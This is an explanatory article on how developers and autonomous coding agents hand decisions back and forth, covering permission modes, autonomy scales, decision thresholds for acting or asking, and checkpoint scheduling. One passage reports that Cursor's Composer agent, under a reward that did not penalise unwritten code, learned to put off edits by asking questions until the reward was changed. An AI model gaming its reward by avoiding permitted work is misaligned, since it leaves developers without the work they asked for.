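# Handoffs between developers and autonomous coding agents

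## What is handed over when an agent writes code

A coding agent is a language model (an AI system that generates text, including code) that works in a loop with tools to read and edit files, run commands and react to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language and the agent does some or all of it. A handoff is a point at which the next decision passes from the person to the agent or back. Someone has to arrange these handoffs by deciding how much the agent does alone, when it stops to ask, when the person steps in, and how to check the finished work.

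A good arrangement gives tight feedback, meaning that people find and correct errors soon after they arise, with little human attention. These two goals conflict. A developer who approves every command may catch mistakes early, but she saves little effort over writing the code herself. One who leaves the agent alone overnight gives it no attention until morning, when a mistake may lie under hours of further work. Some companies now routinely run agents overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Nuro has research agents work through the night and return finished code changes for review by morning. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in a mode where a second AI model, rather than the developer, reviews most actions before they run.

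### One ticket, from request to merged change

Suppose a team maintains a web application where customers store documents. A developer picks up a ticket, a short written request in the team's task tracker, for a way to restore deleted items. The developer starts an agent in the project's repository, which holds the code and its change history. The company has promised customers that deleted documents are permanently erased after thirty days, but this promise appears in neither the ticket nor the code.

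The developer first hands over control before work starts, when she decides what to ask for and what to leave open. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 lecture, advises students to name the behaviour a user should observe, add the constraints that the repository cannot reveal, and let the agent find the rest. The thirty-day promise is such a constraint. People tend to remember these constraints only when they see something that breaks them. The main use of plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything, is to let the developer spot such conflicts early. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code she can then approve the plan and let the edits run, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. She can also edit the plan herself in a text editor.

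Once she approves, the loop begins. UT Austin's lecture separates the software into three layers. The model chooses the next step. The harness, the program around the model, checks that step against its policy and passes it to a tool. The operating system or an outside service then does the work. The model's request for a step is a tool call, such as a search of the repository for the word "delete". The search results are added to the model's input, and the model uses them to choose its next call. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool, so the harness can hold back any action the model chooses.

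Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's account of the loop in its own agent. On this ticket, the agent might find the function that erases a document from the database, replace it with one that only marks the document as deleted, and add a restore button. It might then write automated tests, small programs that check that the code does what it should, run them, fix a failure and run them again. All of this can happen in a single turn, which lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The model makes the initial judgement about whether it has finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context.

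The second place for a handoff is during the turn, at the agent's request. The model may ask a question, such as how long deleted documents should stay restorable, or the harness may show a permission prompt, a request to approve one specific action, such as a command that alters the database. Settings determine how often prompts appear. Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files freely but stops it before most edits and commands. An auto-approve setting removes some or all of those stops. Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the network is off by default and the agent can typically touch only the current workspace. Under one of OpenAI's approval policies, the agent works freely within those limits and asks when it needs to go beyond them.

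Permission prompts let a developer approve or reject an agent's actions, while questions let her clarify what she wants. Discussions of "human approval" often conflate the two. The developer could answer every permission prompt on this ticket sensibly and still receive a feature that breaks the thirty-day promise, because a prompt shows her a command and the mistake is in the command's purpose. Products sometimes link prompts and questions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, to handle routine approvals. Anthropic notes that the mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A developer who turns it on to avoid permission prompts therefore also gets fewer questions about her intentions.

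Third, the person can take control back during the turn, which is called an intervention. In Claude Code, she can press a key to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction that the agent reads as soon as its current calls finish, without ending the turn. She has to be watching, understand what the agent is doing, and be able to undo what it has done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that she can rewind, but the copies do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

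The fourth handoff is review, when the agent submits a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) and a person reads it before merging it into the shared code. UT Austin's lecture distinguishes approving the plan, which decides whether this is the right change to make, from review, which checks whether the change did what it should. According to the lecture, reviewers go wrong when they accept the result because they liked the plan. The suggested remedy is to specify, before any code is edited, what evidence will decide whether the change is accepted. Passing tests would not help much here because the agent wrote them from its own reading of the ticket, so a test that restores a two-year-old document passes and seems to confirm that the change is correct.

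### The same misunderstanding, caught early and late

The times in this example are invented. If a developer sees in the agent's plan that deleted documents will stay in the database indefinitely, she can add a line setting a thirty-day limit. That takes her a minute, and no code has to change. If she notices halfway through the agent's turn, she spends perhaps five minutes stopping the agent, explaining the rule and checking which edits depended on the wrong assumption.

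Correcting the problem takes more time if she catches it at review. She needs ten minutes to explain it and another twenty to read a second version, in addition to the first reading she would have done anyway. The agent's rework may be the smallest part of the added effort. If nobody notices until after release, the team must find the documents it kept too long, erase them, and work out what to tell customers. That could take days, and changing the code would not undo the broken promise.

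The mistake is the same in all four cases, but each case takes more rework, meaning time people spend finding and correcting the mistake and redoing work that relied on it. The developer can correct the mistake early only if the plan shows it. A plan that only proposes to "mark documents as deleted" is accurate, but a hurried reader would have no reason to think about expiry. Early checks also take up the developer's time, including time spent reading plans for tickets that contained no misunderstanding.

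### Scales of autonomy

Engineers described divisions of labour like this long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, which could not then be fully automated, and listed ten ways to divide a decision between operator and computer. The table applies the condensed version of their list, reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), to a single edit of the function that deletes documents.

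| Level | The computer's part | One edit to the delete function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The developer writes the edit |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent lists every way to keep deleted documents |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes one edit |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | A permission prompt appears |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The edit goes in after ten seconds |
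| 7 | Acts, then always informs | The edit goes in and appears on screen |
| 8 | Acts, informs if asked | The edit sits in a log |
| 9 | Acts, informs if it chooses to | The agent may mention the edit in its summary |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The agent reports nothing and accepts no input |

Level 9 is more ordinary than it seems, because a developer who reads only the agent's closing summary relies on the model's selection of what to include.

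*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single scale into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Its main test for a design is the effect on human performance, and its secondary tests include the automation's reliability and the potential harm from its decisions and actions. The four-part split suits the ticket much better than a single scale. The agent can search the repository and trace what depends on the delete function without supervision, while the developer still decides how long to keep documents. Claude Code's Manual mode already makes a crude version of this split by allowing reads and stopping edits.

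Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the person's role instead of the machine's. They keep the model, its tools, its environment and the request fixed (the request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only what the user does:

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when called on or offers suggestions.
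- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant supplies preferences and expertise to an agent that leads, and may have no means of taking over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

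The difference between consultant and approver matters most for the ticket. In the worked example, the agent asks a consultant what the report should achieve, but with an approver it picks a format and asks for confirmation. For the restore feature, the agent would ask a consultant, "What should happen to documents that nobody restores?" It would ask an approver, "I will keep deleted documents indefinitely. Is that all right?" The second question is quicker to answer and much easier to agree to without thinking. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for the approver role. Both messages are escalations, in which the agent passes a decision to a person because of a rule, a risk or its own uncertainty.

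The roles have begun to spread into governance documents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the roles and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank. Feng and colleagues' central claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, seems right to the extent that a very capable agent can still stop before every action. Their proposed test of autonomy fits that claim less well. It finds the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, which sounds much like a measure of capability.

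### Why one setting per task is too coarse

Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table limited its levels of automation to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched the table to cover complex activity by teams of people and machines. Adding a way to restore deleted items takes dozens of such steps. Some, like wording a button, are trivial to reverse, but altering the live database is not. The rule for when deleted items expire depends on something only people at the company know. If the whole job is set to a level of automation low enough for the expiry rule, the developer wastes attention on the button.

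Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper order. A machine that only fetches options ranks low on the scale, but it has considerable power over the outcome if the person has no other way of learning what the options are. An agent that offers three designs for the restore feature, none with an expiry date, has already decided against one, and that was the decision that mattered. Johnson and colleagues would stop using levels as a basis for design and instead map what each party needs from the other. Dropping levels may go too far for coding agents, because a permission prompt is a decision about one step and level 5 describes it well enough.

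Developers already move between autonomy settings, and Osmani (2026), in the practitioner's guide *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, treats several switches within one task as normal. The guide limits autonomy according to risk, ease of reversal and the available verification. By that reasoning, a developer can give an agent more autonomy to rewrite payment code with strong tests and easily reversible changes than to write documentation with no agreed source of truth. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* applies a similar rule to single actions, letting low-risk everyday ones proceed without friction and stopping higher-risk ones for review.

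Sorting actions by risk is an improvement, but it would not have caught the mistake in this ticket. An edit that leaves out an expiry date is small, reversible and confined to the repository, so it is unlikely to trigger a check for dangerous actions. People do seem to respond differently when asked to approve a plan than when asked to permit an action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much attention users pay, but it suggests that people more often have something to add when asked about a plan.

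### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of study settles where handoffs should occur. Decision models show what follows from assumptions about how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, so their results are only as good as those assumptions. NASA and robotics projects show that adjustable autonomy, in which a system changes how much it does alone while running, can work in practice, though mostly with trained operators. Laboratory experiments can isolate how interruptions or long periods of monitoring affect people, but usually in tasks simpler than programming. Tests of agents measure whether a model asks for missing information, often with a simulated user answering. User experiments are closer to real work, including mixed-initiative work, where either the person or the agent may take the next step, but they have few participants. Usage records cover a very large number of sessions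 and show what people did, but seldom whether they were right to do it. Code review data track finished changes and omit errors that no reviewer noticed. Surveys and interviews record developers' own reasons, which may not match their behaviour.

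## Decision models of when to act, ask or check

Decision models calculate which choice has the best expected outcome. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a model that underlies much of the later work on software that offers help unasked. Its example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook and turned emails about meetings into calendar entries. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct. A coding agent that notices another file it might need to change has the same three options.

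### Leave it, ask or act

Horvitz begins with only two choices, acting (A) and not acting. The user either has the goal in question (G) or does not, which makes four outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user:

- u(A, G): the program acts, and the user wanted it to.
- u(A, not G): the program acts, and the user did not want it to.
- u(not A, G): the program does nothing, and the user wanted it to act.
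- u(not A, not G): the program does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

not acting: p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and they cross where the choices are equally good. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the program should act:

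threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The harm is what the user loses when the program acts against her wishes, u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G). The benefit is what she gains when it does something she wants, u(A, G) − u(not A, G). If the harm is three times the benefit, the program should act only when p is above 0.75.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. An unwanted question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but asking is slightly worse than acting when the user did want the action. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting. If questions cause little enough disruption, asking is the best choice over some middle range of p, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

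In an example with invented figures, an agent adding the restore feature finds a second screen that also deletes documents and is unsure whether the developer wants that screen changed too. A wrong edit would take her 60 minutes to find and undo, and leaving out a wanted edit would lose her 20 minutes. A question would take 4 minutes whatever the answer, and the right choice would lose no time. If p is the probability that she wants the edit, the expected loss in minutes is 60 × (1 − p) for making the edit, 20 × p for leaving it out and 4 for asking. Leaving it out is best when p is below 0.2, making it is best when p is above about 0.93, and asking is best in between.

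| Cost of a question | Leave the edit | Ask | Make the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | p below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.93 | p above 0.93 |
| 10 minutes | p below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.83 | p above 0.83 |
| 15 minutes or more | p below 0.75 | never | p above 0.75 |

When a question takes 10 minutes instead of 4, the lower threshold moves by 0.30 and the upper one by only 0.10. With these values, an agent whose questions take longer mainly drops more optional work and becomes only slightly more willing to make edits on a guess.

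Horvitz expected the thresholds to vary with circumstances. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need more certainty before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also let people set the utilities, or just the two thresholds. Anyone who sets a threshold is judging how bad mistakes are, perhaps without noticing. If an agent has no option to ask, a developer who lets it act only when it is at least 90% sure an edit is wanted has implied that an unwanted edit is nine times as bad as a wanted edit is good.

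When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. A coding agent could do this by putting a doubtful edit in a separate commit that the developer can drop. If a wrong edit then wastes 10 minutes instead of 60, the agent can go ahead when the edit has a 0.60 probability of being right, instead of 0.93.

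### What an answer is worth

The example assumes that a question always gets a prompt and complete answer, but NASA and robotics projects had to plan for people who do not answer at all. A more general rule compares how good the agent's best choice is now with how good its best choice would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The difference is the value of information. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question is worth that burden.

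At p = 0.5 in the example, the agent's best guess is to leave the edit, with an expected loss of 10 minutes. A full answer would remove that loss, so a 4-minute question saves 6 minutes on average. The value of an answer peaks at 15 minutes, when p is 0.75, so the agent should never ask a question that takes longer than that. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this value expected regret and concludes that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. An agent may have no idea which of two button labels the developer prefers and still have no reason to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that takes the initiative, points out that an answer has no value as information if it would not change what the agent does next.

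Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with several penalties for asking a question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks was coding, and in all of them the agent could assign probabilities to a known list of possibilities, such as the 100 animals in the guessing game or the 15 diseases in the diagnosis task. Coding often has no such list. On the restore ticket, an agent that has never considered that deleted documents might have to expire gives that possibility no weight, so the calculation provides no reason to ask about it.

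The penalty for asking a question is also hard to set. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on message length. There is no penalty within a word budget (100 words for the agent and 50 for the user), and the penalty then rises steadily until the message reaches twice the budget. This discourages long questions but doesn't account for what the person was doing when the question arrived.

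### Thresholds in coding tools

Horvitz's threshold has had its closest commercial relatives in code completion, where a tool proposes the next few lines as the programmer types. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, replaced utilities with time. A suggestion costs the time to read it plus any wait for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, she saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. The tool should therefore show nothing unless the probability that she accepts is above

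(reading time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a suggestion appears immediately, takes 5 seconds to read, and replaces 30 seconds of writing with 10 seconds of editing. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

Mozannar and colleagues, who include Horvitz, could not use the formula as written. Their best predictor of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, hardly better than guessing the median every time, and they expected writing and editing times to be even harder to predict, so they predicted only whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. On records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers using GitHub Copilot, their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. In a smaller data set from 21 programmers, adding what the programmer was doing raised the accuracy of these predictions from 62%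 to 84%. Tools do not normally have this information, and how disruptive an interruption is depends on it.

The company behind the Cursor code editor trained its model to make a suggestion only when the user is likely enough to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the scheme, in which the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for a suggestion is positive only if the probability of acceptance is above 0.25, so a model trained to maximize reward learns to show nothing below that threshold. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

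*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its training reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. Composer's behavior is consistent with the table above. When asking carries no penalty, the asking range extends from 0 to 1, so the agent has no reason to act while it has any doubt.

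Simple thresholds have two weaknesses that matter for longer work. First, a single fixed threshold is right only if all the actions it governs have similar consequences, as Tang and colleagues show. An agent that is 90% sure should ask before an edit that would take an hour to undo but go ahead with one that would take ten minutes. Second, Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that used the rule to decide when to offer suggestions. It sometimes made many in quick succession, each worthwhile on its own, until its developers limited it to one a minute. Questions from a coding agent add up in the same way, so the fifth in ten minutes burdens the developer more than the first.

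### Choosing checkpoints in a long task

A mistake early in a long task can also spoil later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats placing checkpoints as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to finish the whole task correctly in the least time.

They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks each, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. People checked every step in the first task and only the final result in the other four. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

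Most people followed the same sequence. They checked whether the result looked right (confirmation). If it did not, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one (diagnosis). They then corrected the agent (correction) and waited while it redid the work from that step on. All 40 runs included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

The model turns this sequence into a cost. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Write V(i) for the least expected time needed to finish from step i. The expected time with a checkpoint at j is

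T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

- Confirm is the time to judge whether the work up to step j is right. The person spends it at every checkpoint.
- P(no error) is the product of the success rates of the steps since the last checkpoint. For three steps at 0.9 each it is 0.73. The task then continues from j, at a cost of V(j).
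- P(first error at m) is the probability that every step before m succeeded and m failed.
- Diagnose is the time to read each step from i + 1 to m, so it grows with the distance from the last checkpoint.
- Correct is the time to tell the agent what went wrong.
- Redo is the time the agent takes to repeat steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) appears because the person has vouched only for the work before m. The repeated steps may fail again and need checking again.

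V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible positions of the next checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues find it by working backwards. A check always follows the last step, so the algorithm first finds the time needed to finish from just before that step, then from one step earlier, and so on to the start. At each point it tries every possible next checkpoint and keeps the one that gives the shortest time. The search leaves out correction time because each error needs correcting wherever the checkpoints are.

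A task of two steps is small enough to do by hand. Let every time cost be 1, leave out correction, and let each step succeed with probability 0.9. Starting from the last step, V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.33. V(1) is on both sides because the repeated step can fail too. With one check at the end, the expected cost X of the whole task satisfies

X = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + X) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so X = 1.88

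The second term covers an error in step 1, after which the agent repeats both steps. The third covers an error in step 2 alone. With a check after each step, the cost Y satisfies

Y = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + Y), so Y = 2.67

One final check is clearly better. But if each step succeeds only half the time, checking each step is better, because it costs 8.0 and the final check costs 8.5. The two schedules cost the same when the success rate per step is about 0.62.

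When to check depends on how long a step takes to redo, as well as on its reliability. If the success rate stays at 0.9 but each step takes 10 units of time to redo instead of 1, the total is 4.88 with a single final check and 4.67 with a check after each step. Slow steps therefore justify checks that would not be worthwhile for equally reliable quick steps.

In simulations of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule checks almost every step when the success rate is 0.70 or lower, and only once, at the end, when it reaches 0.99. The best policy for placing checkpoints at random did only slightly worse, so when all steps are about equally risky, the number of checkpoints matters much more than their exact position. If a few steps are much riskier than the rest, the model moves checkpoints towards them.

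### The experiment, and what it leaves open

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played Overcooked in 16. Participants supervised each task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. Intermediate checks shortened the average run by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

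The effect of intermediate checks also depended heavily on where the error was. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The researchers planted an error in each of these paired runs. Each participant also had one run without an error, so that people would not expect a mistake every time. The model's assumed success rates per step were 87.5%, 91% and 93% in the three domains, so roughly one run in three would contain no error. Extra checks only add time on those runs. The 13.54% saving therefore applies to runs with an error, and the average over all runs would be smaller.

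It would be smaller again with current agents. The assumed rates came from the researchers' own trial runs and were in line with benchmarks on which older agents completed about 30% of tasks. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of sixteen linked maths problems, each chain in a single call. It got every problem right in 64 of the chains, which implies a success rate of about 99.4% per problem. Maths problems are not edits to a repository, but at that rate, in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a 16-step task needs only a single check at the end.

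Longer tasks bring the checkpoints back. Zhao and colleagues work out how often to check when the agent throws away everything since the last check if it finds an error. If errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(cost of a check ÷ error rate per step)

where the cost of a check is measured in steps of work. Suppose a check costs as much as ten steps. Their exact formula puts the checks about 27 steps apart at an error rate of 1%, and about 95 steps apart at 0.1%. Making the agent ten times as reliable stretches the gap only about three and a half times. If developers respond by handing over tasks that are ten times as long, each task will need nearly three times as many checks as before.

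The rule depends on each check taking some fixed effort, regardless of how much work there is to review. Zhao and colleagues show that if checking time is strictly proportional to the work done since the last check, checking every step is best, because waiting saves no time. Reading code is partly like that, since twice as much code takes roughly twice as long to read. Waiting is worthwhile because of the fixed effort, which for a developer is mainly that of leaving her other work and remembering what the agent was doing. The experiment did not measure this effort, since its participants had no other work and sat through each run.

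### Asking now or redoing later

Checkpoints catch steps the agent got wrong, but an agent can also carry out every step well and build the wrong thing because the request left something out. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They removed one piece of information from a task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed. The agents could not ask for it, so the results show the effect of timing alone.

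The table gives their results on coding tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Each figure is the share of cases (one task with one model) that the agent solved at least once in three tries.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the request from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
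| An input, such as a data source | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Early answers help most, but on these coding tasks even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none. Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking, which does not match these results. It does match the results for one kind of missing information in a different benchmark of short tool-use tasks, where the success rate was 0.33 with no answer and 0.25 with a very late one. The coding figures are noisy (0.67 for a goal supplied at 50%, 0.81 at 70%) and come from only 18 task variants and three older models.

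Agents also wasted more work when answers came late. The number of steps they took before the answer, but not in runs with full instructions, rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the answer came later. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on waste, since some of that exploration may have been useful anyway. They argue that an answer loses value in proportion to how much of the work already depends on it. The thirty-day rule in the restore ticket affects the database, the delete function and the tests, so the agent should ask about it before writing any of them. It can leave the wording of the restore button until review, because that affects only one line.

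A question takes about the same amount of the developer's time whenever the agent asks it, but the rework it could prevent grows with every step that relies on a guess. If an agent can predict that it will have to ask, it should do so before it starts on those steps. Asking at the very beginning, though, would waste some of the developer's time on questions the agent could answer by reading the repository for a few minutes.

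Rework time can also differ from the time first spent on the discarded steps. *RippleCP* (2026) measured how much time coding agents saved when they could restart from a saved copy of their earlier state rather than from the beginning. The first copy saved 100.0 seconds per task. A second copy, made one step later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no time (measured at −1.1 seconds). A model that estimates redo time from how long the work took the first time can therefore justify checks that save no time.

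### Testing the assumptions on code

Horvitz's rule and Zhou and colleagues' model both require a probability of success, which nobody has for a new ticket. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmark results and updating it as the agent succeeds or fails. That should work for repeated actions of the same kind, but even then a single average can mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic tests, error rates differed sharply from one point in a chain to another. Whether agents can estimate their own uncertainty is an empirical question.

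In the earlier example, where a mistake loses 60 minutes and a question takes 4, overestimating p wastes far more time than underestimating it. An agent that estimates p at 0.95 when it is really 0.5 makes the edit and loses an expected 30 minutes, when asking would have taken 4. An agent that estimates p at 0.5 when it is really 0.95 spends 4 minutes asking, when acting would have lost an expected 3. With figures like these, an agent should lean towards a lower estimate of p.

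Zhou and colleagues also assume that an error spoils all the work after it. Some coding errors do this, such as a wrong choice of database structure, but many don't affect later work. A developer who finds a badly named variable fixes it and keeps the rest. In two runs of the first study, people preferred to fix a small mistake in a finished document themselves. When errors stay local, redoing work takes less effort than the model predicts, and frequent checks are less useful.

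Another assumption is that the person always spots an error at a checkpoint. In the paper's first study, people missed an error in 5 of the 40 runs. A missed error is especially harmful in this model because the person then treats all the work up to that point as correct and looks for later problems in the wrong place. Suppose one plan in ten contains a misunderstanding that would cause an hour of rework, and reading a plan takes five minutes. The reader has to catch at least 83% of the misunderstandings for the checks to save as much time as they take. A tired reader on the tenth plan of the day may well catch fewer, and the checkpoint then takes more time than it saves.

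The main limit on applying the result to coding is the assumption that only time matters and that everyone's time, including the agent's, counts equally. In the experiment, the agent's working time made up 78% of the total, and people spent the rest confirming and diagnosing. Intermediate checks added confirmation time but reduced diagnosis and redoing. A developer waiting at the screen loses a minute for every minute the agent works. If she has gone to do something else, she loses little when the agent repeats ten minutes of work, but every checkpoint interrupts her. Zhou and colleagues' schedule could therefore finish her task sooner and still take more of her attention. A model that suited her would give her minutes more weight than the agent's, which would push the checkpoints further apart.

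Correction time would also no longer cancel out, because it does so only if an error takes as long to explain late as early. In the restore example, the developer could add one line to the plan in a minute but needed ten minutes to explain the same rule at review. A difference like that favours an early check.

### Automated tests and irreversible actions

Automated tests use machine time but almost no human attention, so an agent can run them after nearly every change. They also remove some errors before human checkpoints, and the lower error rate allows the agent to do more work between those checkpoints.

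How much they help depends on which errors they catch. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect check. The odds that a piece of work is wrong after it passes are the original odds multiplied by

(chance that wrong work passes) ÷ (chance that right work passes)

Suppose 10% of edits are wrong, and the tests pass 95% of the right edits and 20% of the wrong ones. Then only 2.3% of the edits that pass are wrong. If the tests also pass 95% of the wrong edits, the figure stays at 10%. When an agent writes its tests from a mistaken reading of the ticket, the result is close to the second case for edits that share the mistake. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because repeated checks reduce the error rate only when they are independent.

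A separate reviewer comes closer to independence. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into agents, using seven coding models. Requiring the agent to pass a check before it could finish sometimes improved accuracy but could raise the cost substantially. On coding tasks, review by a separate critic gave a better balance of accuracy and cost. A critic that sees only the ticket and the code still has no information about the thirty-day promise. As automated checks improve, misunderstandings of this kind will probably make up a larger share of the errors left for people to catch.

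The redo term in Zhou and colleagues' equation is meaningless for irreversible actions. If an agent has permanently erased customers' documents, a checkpoint after that step is too late. The check has to come before the action, so the agent again faces Horvitz's choice between acting and asking. If a wrong action wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 60 and a question still takes 4, the agent should act without asking only when p is above 0.9993. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely for an unfamiliar database command, so in practice the agent should always ask.

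For such actions, Tang and colleagues would apply constraints before any cost calculation. In their framework, the agent may choose only among actions that the user has authorised and that keep the probability of a severe loss below a fixed limit. It then weighs the costs and benefits of the remaining actions, which can include asking for permission. They argue that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, so an agent that treats lack of permission as one more cost will sometimes go ahead without it. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system is thought to be. The assistant in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* follows a simple version of this rule and will look for places to rent a suit but will not order one.

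Rules like these work best when the irreversible step is a single command that software can recognise. On the restore ticket, the irreversible step is the release, so the mandatory check belongs before it. Whoever does the check has to compare the feature with what the company has promised its customers.

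## NASA and robotics systems that shift control

A crew on Mars could not watch every pump in its life-support system, and it could not rely on people on Earth to do so because a radio signal can take 40 minutes to make the round trip. In the 1990s, NASA researchers began building control software that would run by itself for long periods but let a person take over any part of it. Some of these systems ran for months, so there is a record of what went wrong when control passed between the software and people.

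### Four senses of "level"

*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, defines adjustable autonomy as the ability of a system to operate at many levels of autonomy, not just manual or automatic. A person, another system or the system itself may change the level. The paper uses "level" in four senses and illustrates them with a rover. The last column of the table applies each sense to a coding agent.

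| What varies | Rover, from less to more autonomy | Coding agent, from less to more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of commands | "Go straight 10 meters", then "find evidence of stratification in a rock" | "Rename this function", then "let customers restore deleted documents" |
| Number of subsystems | Controls its motion, then its science instruments too | Edits files, then alters the test database too |
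| Override of manual control | Obeys every command, then refuses harmful ones | Runs whatever the developer types, then blocks a command that would wipe the database |
| Duration | Works alone for a day, then for a year | Works alone for a minute, then overnight |

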